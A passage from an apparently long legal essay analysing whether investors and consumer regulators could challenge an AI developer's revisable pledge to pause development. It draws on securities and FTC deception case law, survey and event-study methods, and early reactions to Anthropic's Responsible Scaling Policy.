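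The Supreme Court ruled on an insincere promise in *The Wharf (Holdings) Ltd. v. United International Holdings* (2001). Wharf, a Hong Kong company, wanted a licence to run a cable television system and asked United, an American firm, for help. In return, it orally granted United an option to buy 10 per cent of the new business. Wharf got the licence and then refused to let United buy the shares. Internal documents suggested that it had never meant to, and a jury awarded United $67 million in compensation, plus punitive damages. The Court upheld the verdict, reasoning that selling an option while secretly intending not to honour it is misleading because a buyer normally presumes good faith.

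Wharf had objected that this would turn ordinary broken contracts into securities fraud. The Court answered that United was complaining about more than a broken promise, since Wharf had never intended to keep it. This limits the use of *Wharf* against a developer. To rely on it, an investor would need evidence that Anthropic secretly planned never to pause, whereas the complaint about revisability is that Anthropic kept the freedom to reconsider. United had also bought the option itself, while a share in Anthropic gives its owner no right to a pause, so the promise matters only as information about what the share is worth.

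The omission theory fits better, and an investor might support it with a remark from inside Anthropic. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post about the February rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) says that he led the work on the new policy and had been pushing for the change for about a year. That means he was already arguing for it in early 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic published version 2.2, which kept the promise to pause, and in September it sold the $13 billion of shares.

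An investor who bought in September could say she would have wanted to know about this. Whether Anthropic had to tell her depends on how close it was to adopting the change. One employee arguing for a change, even an influential one, is a little like the junior lawyer with doubts, and companies debate many changes that they never make. If the board had already agreed in principle to drop the pause, repeating the commitment to buyers without saying so would have been a serious half-truth. Karnofsky's remark is evidence only of a campaign for the change, so a plaintiff would need the board's minutes or similar evidence to show that a decision had been made.

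### Vague statements and specific ones

Many investors' suits over companies' claims of virtue fail because the court regards the claims as puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the health insurer Cigna had published a code of ethics stressing integrity and compliance, and its annual reports said it had policies and procedures for following the rules. In 2016 the federal agency that runs Medicare barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in some of its plans because of serious compliance failures, and the shares fell. The appeals court in New York threw out the investors' suit. It considered the code too general to rely on, and noted that Cigna had accompanied its statements in the annual reports with warnings about how complicated and uncertain the rules were.

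The appeals court for California and other western states reached a similar result in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard had promoted its ethics code after an earlier scandal. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found he had violated its standards of conduct. The court held that such a code is aspirational and that publishing one doesn't imply that everyone follows it. It added that SEC rules effectively require companies to publish a code, so treating the code as a guarantee would turn almost any ethical lapse into securities fraud.

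Large developers could use that last point to argue that a framework published under SB 53 only states what California required. But SB 53 also requires developers to follow their frameworks, which makes a framework much less aspirational than a code of ethics. Anthropic published the promises to pause in its early policies before SB 53 existed.

Investors have had more success suing over specific statements about safety. Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and supported this with figures for working time lost to injuries. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investors alleged that the figures were false and that Massey had systematically put production before safety. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss their case, and it later settled for $265 million.

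The investors who sued BP after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the same month had partial success. BP had said its new safety management system would apply across its operations. The investors alleged that it did not cover contractor-owned rigs, which included the Deepwater Horizon. A Texas judge dismissed many of their claims but let some about the system's reach proceed. BP's statements about the system were specific enough to be false, and BP knew which rigs it covered.

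"We commit to pause" is much closer to BP's description than to Cigna's code because it specifies an action and the circumstances in which the company will take it. Still, the Massey and BP plaintiffs could compare the companies' words with injury records and a list of rigs, while an investor in 2023 had no pause to compare with the pledge. A plaintiff would do better to focus on what was already true when Anthropic published the pledge, including the board's power to withdraw it.

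A general declaration of good intentions is unlikely to support a legal claim. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, that the words were not legally binding, and that critics have accused Google of abandoning them. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that its structure is consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety, which is probably too vague as well. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society, which makes the statement hard to prove false.

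### Warnings and forecasts

A company can also protect itself by warning investors about what might go wrong. Courts call this the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. One of its best-known cases concerned Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus for $675 million of bonds stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The bondholders sued when the casino ran into financial trouble. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the prospectus had also warned, in detail, about heavy competition and the risk that a casino with no operating history might not make enough money.

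A company's warning has to match the risk. Telling investors that "our policies may evolve" is too general, like telling bondholders that business is uncertain. The company would have to tell investors that the board may withdraw its promise to pause, and that competition might lead it to do so.

A warning can also become misleading if the event it describes has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the private data of people using its Google+ social network. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court allowed investors to sue over those reports. Similarly, a developer that warns it "may" revise its safety policy after its board has secretly voted to do so is presenting a decision as only a possibility.

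Congress added a stronger protection in 1995, a statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements. Private investors generally can't recover for such a statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Forward-looking statements include plans for future operations, so "we will pause if X" probably qualifies.

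The safe harbour has gaps that matter to AI developers. It covers only companies that file regular reports with the SEC, so it did not protect statements about pausing that Anthropic made while privately owned. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, presumably because investors know least about a company when it first sells them shares. Anthropic therefore can't use the safe harbour to defend its prospectus, though it can still rely on the bespeaks caution doctrine, which judges developed separately.

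Now that Anthropic is a public company, the safe harbour may cover new pledges. But it protects predictions and plans, not statements of present fact. If Anthropic wrote in a new pledge that "only an emergency would allow us to weaken this policy", it would be describing its current rules. If the board could weaken the policy at any time, a warning about the uncertain future of AI would be no defence.

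### Whether a company must update a pledge

In securities cases, courts broadly agree that a company must correct a statement it discovers was false when made. They disagree about whether it must update a statement that was true when made.

In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the appeals court in Chicago held that securities law imposes no duty to update. A company isn't liable for an honest forecast that later events prove wrong, because liability for fraud depends on whether the statement was misleading when the company made it. This holding would help a developer that intended in January to pause and changed its mind in June.

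The appeals court in Philadelphia took a different view in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had told investors that its guideline for debt was in the upper 60 per cent range of total capital. It then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple for $1.7 billion, a purchase that pushed debt to about 80 per cent. Investors who had bought shares before the announcement sued. The court let their claim proceed, reasoning that a jury could find the guideline material and that investors had no reason to expect so large a departure without some warning.

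A safety framework resembles Quaker's guideline. Each describes a limit that the company sets for itself and stays public until the company replaces it, and outsiders can't see the discussions that may lead to a change. But other courts have kept the duty to update narrow, usually by confining it to definite statements. In 1998 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim that IBM should have updated its reassuring remarks about its dividend, partly because they were too indefinite.

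Even on the generous view in *Quaker Oats*, the duty would cover only the time between the board's decision and the announcement. Anthropic has promised to publish by the effective date, which keeps that time short if the board acts quickly. SEC rules give a listed company four business days to disclose an amendment to its senior officers' ethics code, but they set no equivalent deadline for a safety framework.

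### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it three times by November 17. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The final price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Millions of people can now own a stake in the company, directly or through a pension fund, and those who bought in the offering can invoke Section 11.

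The filing contains a good deal about who controls safety decisions. On the cover, Anthropic explains that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board, and that a single special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, insiders could remove one of the checks on revision, and ordinary shareholders could do little about it.

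Those shareholders would also struggle to enforce the arrangements in court. Outside investors can sue over the trust agreement's terms only if they have held at least 10 per cent of a defined class of voting shares for a year, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Very few investors could afford that stake in a company worth around $2 trillion. Any buyer with a loss can still sue over misleading statements.

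According to Sharma, the filing says that Anthropic decides on development and deployment case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. An investor who read this would not expect a fixed rule to govern releases. Sharma also describes a safeguard in the current Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if their case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust can therefore veto some uses of the policy, but not amendments to it.

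Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic listed a risk factor in its prospectus that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could make safety incidents more likely and harm the business. In version 1.0 of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause in exactly this situation. The prospectus describes it as something that might happen to the company and its shareholders. A risk factor is supposed to describe bad outcomes, and this one doesn't rule out a pause, but an investor who read it would have little reason to assume that Anthropic would always stop in time.

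In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company's two remaining promises to delay depend partly on that definition, so investors learned that one condition for a delay might soon be met. But they would have had to read the policy's appendix to find the conditions about rivals.

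The same amendment shows what a delay could cost. Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, and a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, Rijo reports. Owing so much for computers gives a company a strong reason to keep selling what they produce. An investor assessing whether Anthropic could still afford a pause, as it promised in 2023, would want to know whether these contracts let it slow down. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch.

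As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but wants its other proposed measures for slowing AI development to apply across the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors might one day have the opposite complaint from people who relied on the 2023 pledge. Anthropic's chief executive has said the company would stop development if safety proved unattainable. A shareholder who lost money as a result could say that the prospectus had made this seem less likely than it was.

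Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, against 38 out of more than 250 in that of SpaceX, whose offering in June raised $75 billion. But page counts are weak evidence of candour. One clear sentence about the power to withdraw a promise would be more useful to an investor than ten pages on the dangers of AI, and a long list of risks can make that sentence harder to find.

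### Whether candour in a prospectus repairs earlier statements

People who bought shares in the offering have the weakest complaint about the old pledges. Section 11 covers the registration statement, not a blog post from 2023, and a buyer who knew the truth when she bought can't recover under that section. Anthropic had announced the policy rewrite eight months before the filing, so a buyer would struggle to convince a court that she still expected the original promise to hold.

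If the prospectus contains a half-truth, a buyer can recover losses under Section 11, measured from the price she paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Someone who bought at $83 and sold at $60 could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning and sold at $90 lost $21.50 a share but could claim nothing under Section 11, because $90 is above the offering price. She would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness.

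A candid prospectus in 2026 doesn't change what an investor knew when she bought privately in 2023, before the rewrite, and courts judge a statement by what the buyer was told when she bought. The prospectus can even help her case, because it shows that the company knows how to describe the risk plainly. It may also start the time limit on her claim, since she generally has two years after discovering the facts, and no more than five years after the violation, to sue under Rule 10b-5.

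The investor's main problem is that her shares have probably multiplied in value, which leaves her no economic loss for a court to compensate, however badly Anthropic misled her about its safety policy. Anthropic's 2025 funding round valued it at $183 billion, and it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Constantin. An investor who sold early because she expected Anthropic to pause might have lost the later gains, but she would need to show that she sold because of the pledge.

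A recruit who joined because of the pledge may also have received shares. In *Yoder v. Orthomolecular Nutrition Institute* (1985), the federal appeals court in New York treated a woman who took a job partly in return for stock as a buyer of securities. That ruling could give the recruit a claim that consumer law does not offer. But she would have the same difficulty showing a financial loss, and what she lost was more likely the chance to work somewhere whose promises she trusted.

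A prospectus can't correct the original words for the customers, officials and members of the public who had already relied on them, and few of those people will ever read it. Karnofsky's February post was better aimed at them. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically flagged that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". His post can't change what readers believed in 2023, but a regulator could cite it as evidence that the impression was natural.

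## How regulators have proved what an audience understood

Karnofsky admitted that readers could easily have taken Anthropic's policy for a unilateral promise, but this is one insider's opinion, published more than two years after the policy. A regulator would want to show how many people read the policy that way, and that its wording caused them to. It can do this by studying the communication itself and explaining what it conveys, which lawyers call facial analysis. If the message isn't clear enough for that, the regulator needs outside evidence, such as surveys, expert opinion, customers' complaints or the company's own research. Andrews and Maronick (1995) wrote that copy tests had become the main outside evidence in FTC advertising cases.

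### When the text is enough

In the early 1980s Kraft was losing sales of its cheese slices to cheaper imitations. It responded with advertisements saying that it made each slice from five ounces of milk and linking the milk to the calcium children need. The milk figure was true, but processing removes about 30 per cent of the calcium. The FTC decided that the advertisements falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. The commissioners reached this view by looking at the advertisements. In one, milk filled a glass to a five-ounce mark while a mother explained, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow."

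Kraft told the appeals court in Chicago that the five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not know what shoppers infer, and that the law should require a survey whenever a claim is only implied. Kraft's own survey had found that very few people noticed the claims. Flaum (1992), in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, rejected the argument. He wrote that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and that the FTC may rely on its own analysis if a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement".

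Flaum drew on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer whose ad said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they would still owe court costs. The Court thought it was obvious that the ad could mislead people, so it didn't require the state to prove this with a survey.

A regulator would find it harder to treat "we commit to pause" in the same way. The lawyer's advertisement didn't hint at costs, whereas Anthropic had warned readers of version 1.0, one page earlier, that the policy would evolve. Careful people could disagree about whether those readers still expected the commitment to pause to last. Anthropic's page for the British government contains no such warning and would be easier to judge from its text alone, although consumer law barely protects the officials who read it.

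Even in *Kraft*, the commissioners rejected some of the FTC lawyers' allegations about what the advertisements claimed. One set showed children posing for a class photograph and never mentioned imitation slices, so the commissioners did not find that it claimed Kraft's slices had more calcium than imitations. Flaum conceded that there was a compelling policy case for requiring surveys as a rule. Judge Manion, who agreed with the result, worried that a company could test an advertisement, find that it misled nobody, and still lose.

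Kraft's internal records helped the FTC show that the calcium claim mattered to buyers. After a television network, Kraft's own advertising agency and a consumer group had raised concerns about the advertisements, an executive recommended keeping the wording because sales were growing. The FTC inferred that Kraft thought the claim helped sell cheese. The FTC also relied on Kraft's finding that 71 per cent of respondents considered calcium very or extremely important in deciding to buy the slices. Kraft preferred its finding that only 1.7 per cent would stop buying them if told about the lost calcium. The court sided with the FTC.

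In a case about a safety pledge, the equivalent records might be emails in which sales staff said that customers had chosen Claude because of the promise to pause, or warnings from employees that outsiders were misreading that promise.

### What "biodegradable" implied about time

Of the cases here, the ECM BioFilms case is the closest to the problem of an undisclosed power to revise. The company sold an additive that it said made plastic break down faster. It gave manufacturers a logo that said "ECM Biodegradable" but not how long the plastic would take to break down. One expert estimated 30 to 100 years in a landfill. The logo could mislead shoppers only if they assumed a much shorter time, just as a pledge with no stated duration can mislead readers only if they assume it will last.

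The FTC's expert, Shane Frederick of Yale, used pop-up questions that people had to answer, or pay to skip, before they could read a web page. He wrote 60 questions, asked each person one, and collected nearly 29,000 responses. Thirteen per cent of people thought an ordinary plastic bottle would decompose completely within five years, compared with at least 44 per cent when the bottle was labelled biodegradable. The label raised the share from 16 to 44 per cent for a plastic food container, and from 21 to 41 per cent for a plastic bag. The unlabelled products were his controls, since they showed how many people would have held the belief anyway.

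ECM's expert, David Stewart, telephoned 400 people and asked how long something biodegradable would take to decompose. He had no unlabelled product for comparison. Among people who gave a definite time, 64 per cent said five years or less. Many didn't give one, so Stewart calculated that this was 23 per cent of all 400. From the same answers, the commissioners got 30 per cent because they counted more of them as five years or less, and Frederick got 35 per cent.

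According to Kelley Drye's *Administrative Law Judge Rejects FTC's Claim*, the FTC's in-house judge held that the agency had failed to prove that people took "biodegradable" to mean complete decomposition within one year. He also saw problems in Frederick's method. The commissioners reversed him, using five years as the benchmark instead of one. ECM had complained that Frederick left out people who gave vague answers, so the commissioners recalculated his results as if all those people had said more than five years. The label still had a large effect in the recalculated results, which are the figures given above.

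In *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Stranch (2017) upheld the decision for the appeals court in Cincinnati. She thought Stewart's survey was sufficient evidence by itself, so any flaws in Frederick's made no difference. ECM also argued that these consumers were unreasonable, since nothing biodegrades in a landfill within five years. Stranch answered that the test is the public's impression, whether or not it is scientifically correct.

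A developer might similarly argue that no informed person expects a corporate policy to be permanent. *ECM* suggests that this argument wouldn't be enough if many ordinary readers expected the main promise to last. But ECM itself had told manufacturers that its plastic would break down within five years, which made it easier to defend the public's belief as reasonable.

ECM later qualified its claim to say that the plastic would biodegrade in "some period greater than a year", but this didn't help. In Stewart's survey, 24 per cent of people inferred that the plastic would biodegrade in one year, and the commissioners concluded that mentioning a year had led people to expect a time not much longer than that. Anthropic's forecast that most updates would be "incremental" might have had a similar effect, by leading readers to imagine a small change when they read that the policy would evolve,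 but only a test could show whether it did.

### Who thought TurboTax was free

Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, ran television advertisements in which the actors said little except the word "free". Only about a third of American taxpayers could use the free version, because Intuit limited it to "simple tax returns", by its own definition of "simple". In *Opinion of the Commission*, written for the FTC in January 2024, Bedoya concluded from the advertisements themselves that many of them conveyed that viewers could file for free. He then used a survey to answer Intuit's evidence that people had not been misled.

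In March 2022 Nathan Novemsky, another Yale professor, had surveyed 607 people who didn't qualify for TurboTax's free version and had not yet filed their taxes. He showed them no advertisements and asked what they understood about filing for free with TurboTax, and whether they thought their return was "simple" in the advertised sense. Among people who hadn't used TurboTax for three years, 52.7 per cent wrongly thought they could file for free, compared with 24.1 per cent of those who had recently paid for it. In the first group, 55 per cent wrongly thought their return was "simple", as did 28.6 per cent in the second.

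Intuit objected that Novemsky had no control group and so could not separate the effect of the company's advertising from guesswork. Bedoya replied that Novemsky was measuring what people believed after years of advertising, and that almost everyone had been exposed to it. Novemsky had also told respondents not to guess and let them answer that they were unsure or didn't have enough information.

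These precautions reduce guessing, but they don't show where a mistaken belief came from. The in-house judge had given little weight to Novemsky's conclusion that the advertisements were responsible. The commissioners accepted it, partly because about 73 per cent of the mistaken respondents named Intuit's advertisements or website as a source. They also had Intuit's own copy test from the 2020 tax year. About a third of the control group believed they could file for free, compared with 45 to 57 per cent of those who saw the advertisements.

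A survey like Novemsky's would not work well for a safety pledge. Billions of "free" messages had reached American taxpayers, but most people have never read a frontier safety framework. If a regulator asked the public what Anthropic had promised, it would mostly learn what people had guessed or picked up from the news, so the regulator would have to show them the text.

Intuit's expert, John Hauser, challenged the results by comparing people's written answers with their multiple-choice answers and removing people whose answers seemed inconsistent. This cut the figure from 52.7 per cent to about 22.5 per cent. But he had removed some of the people the FTC was most concerned about, including one who knew that only simple returns were free but wrongly thought they qualified because they had "just simple income forms". When Novemsky corrected such errors in Hauser's analysis, the figure was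 46 per cent.

Hauser also ran an experiment with an invented brand called Vertax. He showed one group a TurboTax advertisement with its original disclosures and another group a different advertisement with larger, clearer ones. The groups were about equally likely to say they would start a tax return with Vertax, and Intuit took this as proof that its original disclosures had not misled anyone. Bedoya pointed out that Hauser never asked people whether they thought they could file for free. Both advertisements also used the confusing phrase "simple returns", so they might have been equally misleading. And because they told different stories, Hauser couldn't isolate the effect of the disclosures.

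An AI developer would probably be tempted to reuse two of Intuit's other arguments. The first was that its disclosures were as good as those of 18 other companies. Bedoya called this irrelevant because it didn't show what people had understood, and the same answer would apply to a developer that argued its rivals' frameworks disclosed no more than its own. The second was that few customers had complained. The FTC's lawyers found more than 3,800 critical reviews from a single tax year, and the law does not require any complaints. Bedoya also cited research by Devesh Raval showing that complaint rates are lowest for frauds with the most victims. Complaints would be an even poorer guide to whether a pledge had misled people, because a customer who doesn't know that the board can withdraw it has no reason to complain.

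### Proving it to a judge

The appeals court in New Orleans set aside the FTC's order against Intuit in March 2026. Jones (2026), writing for the court in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, held that deceptive-advertising claims are so similar to common-law fraud that the Constitution requires a federal court, not the agency's in-house judge, to decide them. She did not rule on whether the advertisements were deceptive or whether Novemsky's survey was sound. In *Intuit, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a letter dated June 9, the Department of Justice told Congress that the government will not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling and that the FTC can still bring such claims in federal court.

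The ruling binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, which is how Intuit, a Californian company, had its case heard in New Orleans. Anthropic could probably do the same.

This makes *Kraft* and *ECM* less helpful to the FTC than they look. In both cases the appeals court deferred to the commissioners because of their experience with advertising. A trial judge who hears the evidence herself owes the agency no such deference on what a text implies or whether a survey is reliable. Jones noted that the FTC might also have to meet a higher standard of proof. Surveys are therefore likely to matter more than they did when the commissioners could decide a case themselves.

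The FTC had already learned from its case against DirecTV, a satellite television company, how hard this can be. It alleged that DirecTV promoted a low monthly price without adequately disclosing that customers had to sign up for two years and would pay more in the second. It challenged thousands of advertisements in print, on television and online, and argued that they left a common net impression. In August 2018, partway through the trial, a federal judge in California ruled for DirecTV on most of the case. According to Bedoya, the judge found that the advertisements adequately disclosed the offer's details and were unlikely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC later dropped the rest of the case.

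A regulator suing over Anthropic's pledges would face a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. The texts containing those pledges disclosed different things, so evidence of how people understood one would be weak evidence of how they understood the others. The regulator would do better to choose one or two texts and test separately how people understand each.

Private plaintiffs may also need outside evidence. A customer of Champion Petfoods sued over descriptions such as "biologically appropriate" on its pet food. According to the blog Daily Intake, he lost in the federal appeals court in Chicago in 2021 because he had only his own testimony to show that a reasonable consumer would be deceived. A subscriber who offers only her own testimony that she believed in the pause could lose for the same reason.

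### What makes a survey convincing

Survey respondents have to come from the group that was allegedly misled. Novemsky excluded taxpayers who qualified for the free version, because the advertisements were true for them. For a claim on behalf of Claude's subscribers, the respondents should be people who pay for an AI service or might. A survey of AI policy researchers would provide little evidence of what those people understood.

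Open questions should come before closed ones. An interviewer who begins by asking whether the company can withdraw its promise suggests a possibility that many readers would never have considered. She should first ask what the page says the company will do, and record the answer in the person's own words. Closed questions are still useful for people who noticed something but didn't mention it, if they can answer "not sure". The people who classify the written answers should not know which version each respondent saw, because the results in both *ECM* and *Intuit* changed a good deal depending on how the answers were classified.

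The control has to match the question. Frederick wanted to know what the word "biodegradable" added, so he removed it. To measure the effect of an omission, a researcher should add the missing sentence and change nothing else, which Hauser failed to do.

There is no fixed percentage of people who must be misled to prove deception. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, the appeals court in Cincinnati was unwilling to overturn a finding of deception where an advertisement misled 10 or 15 per cent of buyers. In *Telebrands* (2005), which concerned a belt for toning the stomach muscles, the FTC accepted a range of 10.5 to 17.3 per cent. These figures are benchmarks for judging a survey, but a court may still reject a survey that meets them.

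### A copy test for a safety pledge

Suppose a regulator recruits 800 adults who pay for an AI service or are considering one. (The results in this example are invented.) The regulator shows them a two-page policy from a fictional developer, so that news about Anthropic doesn't influence them. Like version 1.0, the policy includes a bold commitment to pause, a statement that the policy will evolve and a forecast that most updates will be incremental.

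A computer randomly assigns 400 people to read this text. The other 400 read the same text with this sentence added directly after the commitment: "Our board can withdraw this promise at any time, including when X is close." In the real test, a description of the danger would replace X.

The regulator asks all respondents what the company will do if its model becomes dangerous, and how long they expect that commitment to last. It then asks whether the company can drop the commitment whenever it chooses. Respondents can answer "yes", "no", "the policy doesn't say" or "not sure", and the order of the first two varies from person to person.

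In the group that read the original text, 184 people, or 46 per cent, say that the company cannot drop the pledge at will. In the group that also read the notice, 72 people, or 18 per cent, say so. Those 18 per cent may have skimmed the page, guessed or disbelieved the notice. Some people in the first group presumably answered carelessly too, so the regulator subtracts the control figure:

46 − 18 = 28 percentage points.

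Another sample of the same size would give a slightly different result. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 400 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 400) ≈ 0.031.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 6 points either way, so the interval runs from roughly 22 to 34 points. Even the lower end is above the percentages in *Firestone* and *Telebrands*.

This would be strong evidence that the text leaves a significant minority with a false belief, and that one plain sentence would correct it for many of them. Because both groups read that the policy would evolve, it would also show that this general warning was not enough to prevent the false belief. If the control figure had been 40 per cent instead of 18, the net effect would have been only 6 points, and the developer could have blamed inattentive readers.

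The developer would still have good replies. Some respondents may have meant that the company would be wrong to drop its pledge, not that it lacked the power to. Their answers to the open questions could help show which they meant. The regulator also made everyone look at the policy, whereas most actual subscribers never saw it. And the margin of 6 points covers only random sampling error, not errors from a badly chosen sample or a confusing question.

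A harder problem is that a test run in 2026 can't show what people would have thought in 2023. Respondents who have since read about AI companies rewriting their policies may be more sceptical than the first readers were. If so, the test would understate the original misunderstanding. But public concern about AI has also grown, which might make people take a promise to pause more seriously. Developers could avoid this uncertainty by testing a pledge before they publish it.

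The test also would not show that the mistake affected anyone's choices. To find that out, the regulator could ask both groups how likely they are to subscribe, or what they would pay. If the notice made no difference to their answers, the developer would have better evidence than Kraft's 1.7 per cent, because the evidence would compare people's choices with and without the missing fact.

### Reading the share price

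Investors can use surveys too, but when a company's shares trade publicly, lawyers usually look at the price. An event study estimates how much of a day's price movement was due to a particular piece of news. An economist first uses past returns to work out how the shares normally move with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return,

where α is the shares' average return when the market is flat and β is how strongly they respond to the market. The difference between the actual and the expected return is the abnormal return.

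Suppose a listed developer's shares have an α of zero and a β of 1.5, and the developer withdraws its pledge on a day when the market rises 1 per cent. The shares should rise 1.5 per cent. If they fall 4.5 per cent, the abnormal return is minus 6 per cent. A return that extreme is very unlikely to be chance if the standard deviation of the shares' abnormal returns is 2 per cent, but chance is a plausible explanation if it is 4 per cent, as it might be for a volatile technology company. Even a clear result may be hard to interpret if the developer released a new model on the same day.

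The leading dispute over such evidence concerns Goldman Sachs. The bank had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling a mortgage investment called Abacus without disclosing that a hedge fund betting against the investment had helped choose what went into it. Goldman's shares fell about 13 per cent that day. Shareholders led by the Arkansas Teacher Retirement System sued, arguing that the bank's reassuring statements had kept the share price from falling to its proper level, though not that they had pushed it up.

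Goldman answered that the press had reported on its conflicts of interest on 36 earlier dates without moving the share price. It argued that the price fell in April because the SEC sued, not because investors learned that its general statements were false.

In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider how generic a company's statement was when deciding whether it affected the stock price. If the statement was vague, a fall in the price after specific bad news is weaker evidence that the statement had affected it. Justice Barrett gave the example of a company that says it has faith in its business model and later reports disappointing quarterly earnings. But the Court also held that the company must prove that its statement did not affect the price.

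The appeals court in New York ended the class action in 2023 because it found too large a gap between Goldman's general statements and the detailed accusations that followed. It asked whether the price would have fallen if Goldman had told the truth in equally general terms. Goldman's expert had searched hundreds of analysts' reports and found none that referred to the statements. This helped the bank, because a statement that analysts never mention probably had little effect on the price.

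Investors suing over a promise to pause would have a closer match between the original statement and the later correction than Goldman's shareholders did, because the promise is specific and an announcement withdrawing it would be about the same subject. They would still want to find analysts who had discussed the pledge, ideally with an estimate of what a pause would cost.

Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, so there is no share price to study for its past rewrites of its safety pledge. Economists commonly estimate α and β from several months of daily returns, so even a change made in the first weeks of trading would be difficult to assess. For the period before trading began, the best evidence may be in the files of the funds that bought shares privately. If a fund's memo valued the company on the assumption that it would pause, or that it wouldn't, the memo would show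 what at least one investor had understood.

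## What readers of AI safety pledges took them to mean

Nobody appears to have published a copy test of an AI safety pledge, or a survey asking people what such pledges promise. The evidence is forum comments, memories of private conversations, news reports and open letters. Almost all of it concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the most detailed parts come from people who follow AI safety closely. Much of it dates from after February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Disappointed readers may remember trusting the company more than they did, and sceptics may remember having stronger doubts than they did. What people wrote before that change therefore deserves more weight.

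### Reactions before the rewrite

Some of the earliest reactions appeared under Anthropic's 2023 announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. One commenter praised the company for committing to pause training if its tests revealed dangerous capabilities, and quoted the policy's bold sentence in support. Another comment criticized the policy's security commitments as "merely aspirational". So commenters were already distinguishing firm promises from soft ones, and at least one thought the pause was firm.

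Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the pause in the same year against a critic who had written that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to continue. Mowshowitz reproduces Hubinger's answers in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Hubinger said that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence, and called the criticism an "exceedingly lazy" take. He added that the security conditions could trigger a pause on their own.

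In 2026 critics cited this exchange as proof that Anthropic's staff had presented the pledge as binding. Hubinger replied that he had only been describing the limits the policy set, and had never claimed that Anthropic couldn't change them. His explanation fits the wording of the critic's complaint, as Mowshowitz quotes it, which is about the conditions for a pause and not the power to amend them. But someone who hears that the conditions for a pause are very clear will naturally expect a pause when they are met, as Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. In his view the policy left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came, since they could change the policy if they didn't.

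Hubinger seems to have taken the pledge seriously himself, since he predicted a substantial chance that it would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. According to Mowshowitz, the market's probability was about zero by April 2026. Anthropic had already removed the promise by then, so that price is poor evidence of what readers believed in 2023. Prices from 2023 or 2024 would be more useful but still hard to interpret, because traders could have bet against a pause either because they expected Anthropic to rewrite the policy or because they expected it to finish its safeguards on time.

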